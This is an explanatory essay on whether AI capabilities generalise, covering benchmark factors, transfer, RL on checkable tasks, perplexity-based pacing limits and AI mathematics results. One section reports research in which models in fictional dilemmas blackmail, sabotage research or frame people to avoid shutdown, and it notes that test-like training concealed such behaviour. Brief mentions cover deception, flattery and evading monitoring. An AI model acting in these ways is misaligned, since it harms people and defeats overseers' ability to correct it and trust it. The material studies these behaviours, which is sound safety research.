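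Comparing models over several years is harder, because tests go out of date. A test on which every model scores 0 or 100 per cent can't separate them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way around this that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. It assumes that each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

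$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

With a slope of 2, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12 per cent and a model one unit above it scores 88 per cent. Models three and four units above both score over 99 per cent, so distinguishing them requires a harder benchmark. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can fit all the numbers together and compare two models with no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks, and the ranking was much as users of the models would expect. Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and admits that a single number for capability is an over-simplification.

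In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns in scores beyond the common factor. The largest distinguished models that were good at agentic work, such as operating software over many steps, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three related factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests, but nobody has found abilities that vary independently of each other.

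The pattern also holds for raw prediction. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) measured how well the networks underlying 19 recent reasoning models predicted web text, computer code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the networks' training data ended. Perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, though the correlation was sometimes weaker on individual datasets within them.

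### Shared training or transfer

A common factor could appear without any transfer between subjects. Three laboratories might use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute on mathematics and the same amounts on law. If each tenfold increase adds 20 points in the subject it is used for and nothing in the other, their models could score 20, 40 and 60 in both subjects. The scores would correlate perfectly and one factor would explain all the variation, even though training in mathematics had not improved any model's law score. Burnham raised this possibility for real models, since developers try to improve on all the benchmarks at once.

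Ilić and Gignac (2024) raised a similar doubt, drawing on research into human intelligence. They found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, but left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have been taught. The range of model sizes also inflates any such factor, because almost any two scores will rise together in a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 3 to 12, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

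Burnham found that the Claude models were stronger at coding and agentic work than expected from their general level. Anthropic had concentrated on those areas, so the finding gives the objection some support.

To separate transfer from shared training, researchers have to change the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues pretrained networks on ordinary text, then trained them further on a limited amount of Python code. They calculated how much more Python a fresh network of the same size would need to perform as well, and treated that extra amount as the data pretraining had effectively supplied. When Python was scarce, pretraining on English text was worth many times the amount of code the network had seen. This benefit grew with network size to the power 0.38, so a network ten times larger gained about 2.4 times as much. When Python was plentiful,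 pretraining on text added little and could even make small networks perform worse. The separation wasn't perfect, because ordinary web text contains some code.

Together with GPT-2's French results, this is good evidence that some transfer occurs and that larger models show more of it. The inference from the common factor still doesn't hold, because that factor would look much the same with a little transfer or a lot. In the experiment, transfer helped most where data was scarce, which is useful for the "solve intelligence" strategy because many unsolved problems have little data. But Python is full of English words and people discuss it constantly in English, so a scientific field with few written sources might benefit much less.

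### The representation-convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bolder explanation for general ability: all good networks are approaching the same picture of the world. A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces in its inner layers, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and text would be two kinds of shadow of the same world, so networks trained on either should develop similar representations as they improve.

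The main test used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, a vision model picks out the ten others it represents most similarly. A language model does the same using only the captions, and the score is the share of the ten that both models pick. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, although the language models had not been trained on pictures. Vision models that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

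Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, as Goldblum and colleagues also found, which narrows the options further.

Agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance, but it means the models disagree about more than eight of the ten nearest pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

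Critics have since weakened the case. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve images by repeatedly choosing the ones they like, and gradient descent trained the others to copy those images. The pictures were nearly identical, but the networks represented them very differently. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. The network trained by gradient descent lacked such clean controls, and changing its weights mostly distorted the whole picture. The comparison shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee equal representations, but each network learned only one image, so it isn't direct evidence about training on vast and varied data.

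Two papers from 2026 challenge these measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) found that some similarity scores rise just because networks get wider or deeper. After correcting for this, convergence in the overall shape of the representations largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours survived. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues) tested that remaining agreement by enlarging the collection from about a thousand examples to millions, and it dropped substantially. The larger collection is a harder test. If a collection contains only two pictures of dogs, any two models that recognise dogs will pair them, but with thousands of dogs the models have to agree on which ones are most alike, and they mostly don't. The paper also found that newer language models did not continue the trend towards closer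 agreement with vision models.

Different networks still group things in roughly similar ways. This could help a model connect words with images, but it is far from a single representation that every sufficiently good network will learn. This rough similarity is also consistent with the weak transfer to unfamiliar kinds of data that Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found in small networks.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

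In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes the strongest case for measuring general capability with one number, perplexity. He argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can give likely text a short code. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, measured before any later training, and he published OpenAI's own record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the perplexity in that record has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

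Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. In nats, that is a perplexity of about 2. This is far below the figures for ordinary prose because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code, which is more predictable.

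Perplexity per token is not directly comparable between laboratories, because their systems split words into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats on a certain word. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 20. If another laboratory's system splits the same word into two tokens, the loss is 1.5 nats for each and the perplexity is only 4.5, although the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit. Measuring the loss per character easily corrects this, as OpenAI staff quickly pointed out. Another worry was that newer models train more heavily on code, which might make them look better than they are on OpenAI's test, but Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of text makes little difference.

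Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that such a model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a subtler change to the training objective was cheating or ordinary research. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a flawed limit could be improved over time.

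Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out everything a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives most of the figures he used. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

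| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's own perplexity record also suggests that loss can miss gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

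Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress perplexity doesn't capture. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from the perplexity of the underlying network and the release date of the finished model. These two factors accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores among his 19 models. For a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best openly available models rose by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because laboratories would put more effort into the training that the cap didn't cover. Kaplan expects this shift and considers it dangerous, because he thinks reinforcement learning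 is more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

He would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The measure of overall capability is again a single number, with the weaknesses that Epoch AI and Burnham describe. Two models with the same score can differ a lot in what they do well, and a laboratory can raise a score by training for the tests. Perplexity is harder to improve by accident or by training for the tests, but it has no fixed relation to any particular skill. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7 will be. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

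## Training on mathematics and code: does it help elsewhere?

If about half of recent progress came from something other than better text prediction, much of that half probably came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Most of those problems are in mathematics and programming, because a computer can mark them easily, whereas it can't mark a business plan or a theory of ageing in the same way. The plan to solve intelligence first therefore depends heavily on whether a model that gets better at contest problems also gets better at everything else.

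### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, step by step

Training starts with a problem whose answer the trainers know. The model writes several solutions without being shown how to reach the answer. The solutions differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program then gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

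The check depends on the subject, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of check in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. For mathematics, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one, allowing for different ways of writing the same expression. For code, a program ran what the model wrote and gave the reward only if the code passed every test. Answers to science questions are often sentences, so a small language model judged whether they agreed with the reference answer.

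Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A popular method, *group relative policy optimisation*, compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group to get its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each right solution has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Gradient descent then raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A cap removes any further gain from changing a token's probability by more than about 20 per cent at a time. Training then continues on other problems.

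If only one of eight solutions is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cheng and colleagues therefore removed problems that a weak model solved at least 15 times in 16, and problems that a stronger model never solved.

Every token in a solution gets the same credit, so when a model reaches the right answer by luck, training also reinforces the bad steps that led to it. In a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever told Patel that a model may also take thousands of steps on one attempt and learn nothing until the end, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

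### Training in one domain and testing in others

Two studies published a month apart in 2025 seem to disagree about transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Across 16 benchmarks, the training raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects it covered and lowered it by 3.19 points in other subjects. The whole average loss comes from three models, which each lost more than 23 points. Still, only six of the 18 improved outside their training subjects. Eight scored lower even in the subjects they had trained on, so some of the training recipes were probably poor.

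Because those recipes varied so much, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights that could already reason step by step and trained separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code, or other subjects that require a lot of knowledge. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.13 points but lowered the combined score on everything else by 1.81. Code scores rose, but scores on knowledge-heavy tests in areas such as law, finance and medicine fell.

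Hu and colleagues' explanation is that mathematics and code both involve reasoning in definite logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence from a long document. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions doesn't fit this explanation well, because it improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy tests. Transfer was weak in these experiments but not always absent. The mathematics experiment came out differently with another starting model, from Meta's Llama family, which gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere.

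In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result. They trained two versions of a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. One learned to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, a form of *supervised fine-tuning*. The other used reinforcement learning and received only the final answers. The table gives average scores out of 100.

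| Tests | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues found that training by copying damaged a model's performance on ordinary tasks, while reinforcement learning didn't. They found a similar difference among more than 20 existing open models. They report an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on other reasoning tasks, but its four scores average 51.0.

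Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less because it trains the model on solutions the model wrote itself. It mainly altered the probabilities of logical words such as "But" and "So", while copying also altered those of many words irrelevant to the task. The evidence is mixed. On the tasks that need little reasoning, one measure of change inside the network was almost the same for both versions (36.9 and 38.2), even though the versions' scores differed by 32 points.

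The two studies' results probably differ partly because they started from different models. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, so it could continue text but not reliably answer questions. After mathematics training, its score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 65.4. That gain seems more likely to come from learning to give a proper answer than from learning to plan. Without that benchmark, the average gain on other reasoning tasks drops from about 21 points to just under 10, which is still substantial.

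### New skills or old ones

Cheng and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from a different domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output without running it improved much less unless the model had trained on them. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

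They think pretraining explains the difference. The model has already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science from the internet, and almost any reinforcement learning helps to bring that knowledge out. Earlier experiments that they review even raised mathematics scores with rewards for wrong answers, or with random rewards, which can't teach mathematics. The effect was strongest in Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, and the controlled experiments on transfer mostly used Qwen models or their descendants. So when code practice improves a Qwen model's mathematics, the model may not have learned any mathematics from the code. In Hu and colleagues' survey, models trained only on code gained 15.4 points in mathematics and 9.5 in code.

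Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps to distinguish new abilities from old ones. On AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, reinforcement learning made Cheng and colleagues' smaller model more likely to be right on a single attempt, but the original model caught up when each had 64 attempts. The training had apparently made the model better at producing solutions it could already find. Their larger model, after training, stayed ahead of its original version at every number of attempts they tested.

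Logic puzzles gave clearer evidence of new skill. In a zebra puzzle, the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. After training on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, the smaller model scored 39 out of 100 on these puzzles and could solve ones that the original model failed even with many attempts. Three models of the same size, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1 or less. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model new skills, but in this case the model needed practice on the puzzles themselves.

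### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Most useful work has no answer key, so laboratories often train a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. Training a language model to raise these scores is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far gains transfer between this method and training with a checker. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the kind of reward separately.

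| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The chat scores are the percentage of comparisons in which another language model chose the model's response over a rival's. Chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, even though it used no reference answers. Mathematics training also made the model much better at chat, but its chat scores levelled off far below those of the version trained on chat. More checkable questions didn't close the gap, since an earlier model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, had almost the same chat scores as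 the mathematics version.

Training on chat therefore helps mathematics more than training on mathematics helps chat. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model already encodes some idea of correct reasoning, so it can stand in for the checker. A checker that looks only at the final answer doesn't measure tone, relevance or completeness. The results are also consistent with the model already having much of its mathematical ability, since 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise its mathematics score to 76.4.

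One weakness of the chat comparison is that the reward model and the judge are both trained networks and may share biases that people don't have. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for chat training, but their order stayed the same. On Arena-Hard, the gap remained after they corrected for length and formatting. The asymmetry looks real, but it concerns the quality of single replies, which is a small part of open-ended work.

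### From small models to frontier ones

The models in all these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and one of Yin and colleagues' training runs used about as much compute as a single chip provides in a day. Frontier laboratories train far larger models for much longer, so they could see more transfer. Hernandez and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining for a new domain grows with model size, but the new experiments show no such trend for reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion weights. In Hu and colleagues' survey, larger models gained more in the subjects they trained on, without a matching gain elsewhere. The range of sizes tested is too narrow to establish what happens at the frontier.

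The training differs in kind as well as amount. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that transfer studies, such as the one by Huan and colleagues, trained models in one domain without tools. Frontier models run code, search the web and work through long tasks, and they are trained in many domains at once. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that later training at that scale improves many abilities together. But o3 was trained on many kinds of task, so outsiders can't tell which gains came from transfer and which from direct training.

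The small experiments are most useful for interpreting claims about the large models. A higher score in an untrained subject can come from better formatting, from knowledge the model already had, or from a new skill that carries over. Only a new skill of this kind would help much with an unsolved problem.

### Amodei and Sutskever on generalisation

Amodei expects broader training to help reinforcement learning, as it helped pretraining. He told Patel that laboratories began with contest mathematics, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He also says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

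Patel objected that if models generalised well, Amodei wouldn't need to treat checkable tasks as a separate case. Amodei answered that the generalisation he has seen makes him almost sure the approach will work. His remaining doubt is about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He worries that models might master every checkable task but only some of the others.

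Yin and colleagues' results support a modest version of his claim, since training with a checker improved open-ended replies. Cheng and colleagues' data offer a small test of whether broader training helps with unfamiliar tasks. On two benchmarks outside all six training domains, their 7-billion-weight model did somewhat worse than the best of the more narrowly trained models. Their 32-billion-weight model tied on one and led by 5.5 points on the other. This hints that broader training helps larger models, but two benchmarks are very weak evidence. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

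Sutskever says models generalise "dramatically worse than people". His example is a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He finds this hard to reconcile with the same model's excellent scores on difficult tests.

He offers two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or the people who design the training may be aiming at the tests, perhaps without meaning to. Nobody had to choose the data for pretraining because it used everything, but reinforcement learning teams have to decide which tasks to build, and they want the next model to look good at release. If models also generalise poorly, their test scores will overstate how useful they are.

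Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so, because laboratories collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

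Some of the transfer experiments show the effect he describes. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics, its AIME score was 5.9 points higher than after training on a mixture of difficulties, but its score on an easy programming test was 9.2 points lower. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between mathematics and other subjects widened as mathematics training went on. The analogy proves less than it seems to, because anyone who does very well after 100 hours is obviously talented. A laboratory can also pay for the 10,000 hours once and copy the result for every user, so this kind of training is worthwhile wherever practice problems exist, though not for a disease that no one knows how to cure.

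Sutskever also answers the suggestion that people learn quickly because evolution prepared them. He accepts this for vision and movement, but argues that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. He concludes that people may have a better learning algorithm. This is a good argument against a built-in talent for programming, but evolution could still have supplied more general abilities, such as language and planning, that programmers reuse.

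The two men are partly talking about different things. Amodei could be right that gains spread across a widening range of tasks, even if models need far more practice at each task than a person would. AI's recent successes in research mathematics don't show which of them is right, because a computer can check a proof. Better evidence would be steady improvement at tasks that computers can't check and no laboratory has trained models to do.

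### Whether good behaviour transfers

Laboratories face the same problem with values. They can't train a model on every situation in which it might do harm, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. A model acting on its own could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases.

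The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the example responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of that data. But training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits of a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The result is also a clear example of the problem Sutskever suspects in tests of ability.

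A very different dataset worked better. In each conversation, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why. The model has no tools and no decision of its own to make. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result they had got from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did best on the wider audits. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

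Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories involved blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think this training works because it teaches reasons and character as well as actions. They say they don't fully understand the effect, and they tested it mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

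Earlier training documents can also change how a model generalises from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. This is inductive bias again, since the examples fit more than one set of values and the earlier documents influence which one the model adopts.

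Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where they had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each method targeted one failure that public benchmarks could already measure, whereas a model's character also has to generalise to situations nobody has thought to test.

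## General models against purpose-built ones in mathematics and protein structure

DeepMind's purpose-built systems took the early lead in both contest mathematics and protein structure prediction. In mathematics, general language models caught up within a year and then far surpassed them. In protein science, the best-known projects have used general models to run the specialised ones, not to replace them.

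### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) explains that contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to answer six problems. Each problem is worth seven points. In July 2024 DeepMind tried that year's problems with two systems, AlphaProof for algebra and number theory and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry.

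AlphaProof writes its proofs in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Lean keeps a list of the statements still to be proved, called goals, and the user changes the list with commands called tactics. To prove that $n(n+1)$ is even for every whole number $n$, a user can tell Lean to treat even and odd $n$ separately, which replaces one goal with two that can each be proved with a little algebra. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

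A proof in Lean resembles a board game in which tactics are the moves and Lean checks that each one is legal. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer* describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning. Go has at most 361 places to put a stone, but a proof can continue in unlimited ways, so the language model proposes a few promising tactics and the search explores those. Proofs that Lean accepts become training data for the network.

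AlphaProof also needed far more practice problems than anyone had written in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is usually still usable for practice because the system can try to prove or disprove it.

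People translated all six contest problems by hand, because a wrong translation would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof then kept training as it worked on them. For a hard problem, it generated many variations, such as special cases, and trained on them until it could prove the original.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that mechanically derives every consequence it can from a diagram. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests something to add to the diagram, and the program resumes from there. For example, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, it helps to join the midpoint of the base to the top, which gives two identical triangles.

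Together the systems solved four of the six problems completely and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) presents this as a step towards general intelligence with advanced mathematical reasoning. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation, but AlphaProof took up to three days, far longer than the students had. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

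### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 with a language model, the minimum for gold. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI researchers Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown used a general-purpose reasoning model. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit and without Lean or the internet. Three former IMO medallists marked its proofs. DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and the contest's own markers graded its answers. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was again a combinatorics problem.

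The switch from Lean to prose made human translators unnecessary, but it also removed the automatic proof checking. Lean rejected AlphaProof's invalid steps, whereas these models had to detect their own mistakes in pages of text.

The general models had not yet overtaken the specialised ones. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that proves theorems in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. The word "general" also needs some qualification, because DeepMind had prepared its Gemini model for the contest. The company said it had trained the model on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The model could still do everything else a language model does. Wei said that OpenAI's result, by contrast, did not come from a narrow method made for the task.

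### Open problems in 2026

Research problems are a better test than contest problems of whether a model can solve other people's problems. Contest problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours, whereas research problems may have no solution that anyone can reach.

In early 2026, AI companies still gave their models a lot of help. OpenAI entered First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers had never been published. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes OpenAI's first attempts as a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules. OpenAI later said that an unreleased model could handle such questions with a simple prompting strategy. In August it published ten new results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports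 that a model found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total, and that people then worked with it to prepare the papers.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

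| | DeepMind's two systems, 2024 | OpenAI's and DeepMind's language models, 2025 | OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Six from the IMO | Six from the IMO | About 4,000 open problems |
| Translation by people | All six problems | None | None for most results |
| Form of the solutions | Formal proofs | Proofs in English | Papers, many with Lean proofs |
| Time or compute | Up to three days a problem | Two sessions of four and a half hours | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
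| Outcome | 28 points out of 42 | 35 points out of 42 | Progress on 372 problems |

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release a few days later. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 problems, about 234, as fully solved and said it had solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The full solutions amount to 6 per cent of the problems the model tried. Leech et al. estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures used as much compute as the successes, the cost per result is about eleven times higher, which is still much less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

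Some earlier AI successes were counterexamples. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes how a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. These successes may reflect computers' skill at searching for examples, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the October results. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, which usually takes an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

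### The Riemann hypothesis

In one of the October papers, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero is a complex number with a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part of these zeros is always exactly 1/2. The model proved that it is never above 7/8. By symmetry it is never below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip between 0 and 1.

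The bound limits how far the number of primes below $x$ can differ from the standard estimate. Ignoring smaller factors, the limit is $x^{7/8}$ with the new result and would be $x^{1/2}$ if the Riemann hypothesis is true. For $x = 10^{16}$, below which there are about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ primes, those limits are about $10^{14}$ and $10^{8}$. This paper did not come from OpenAI's usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

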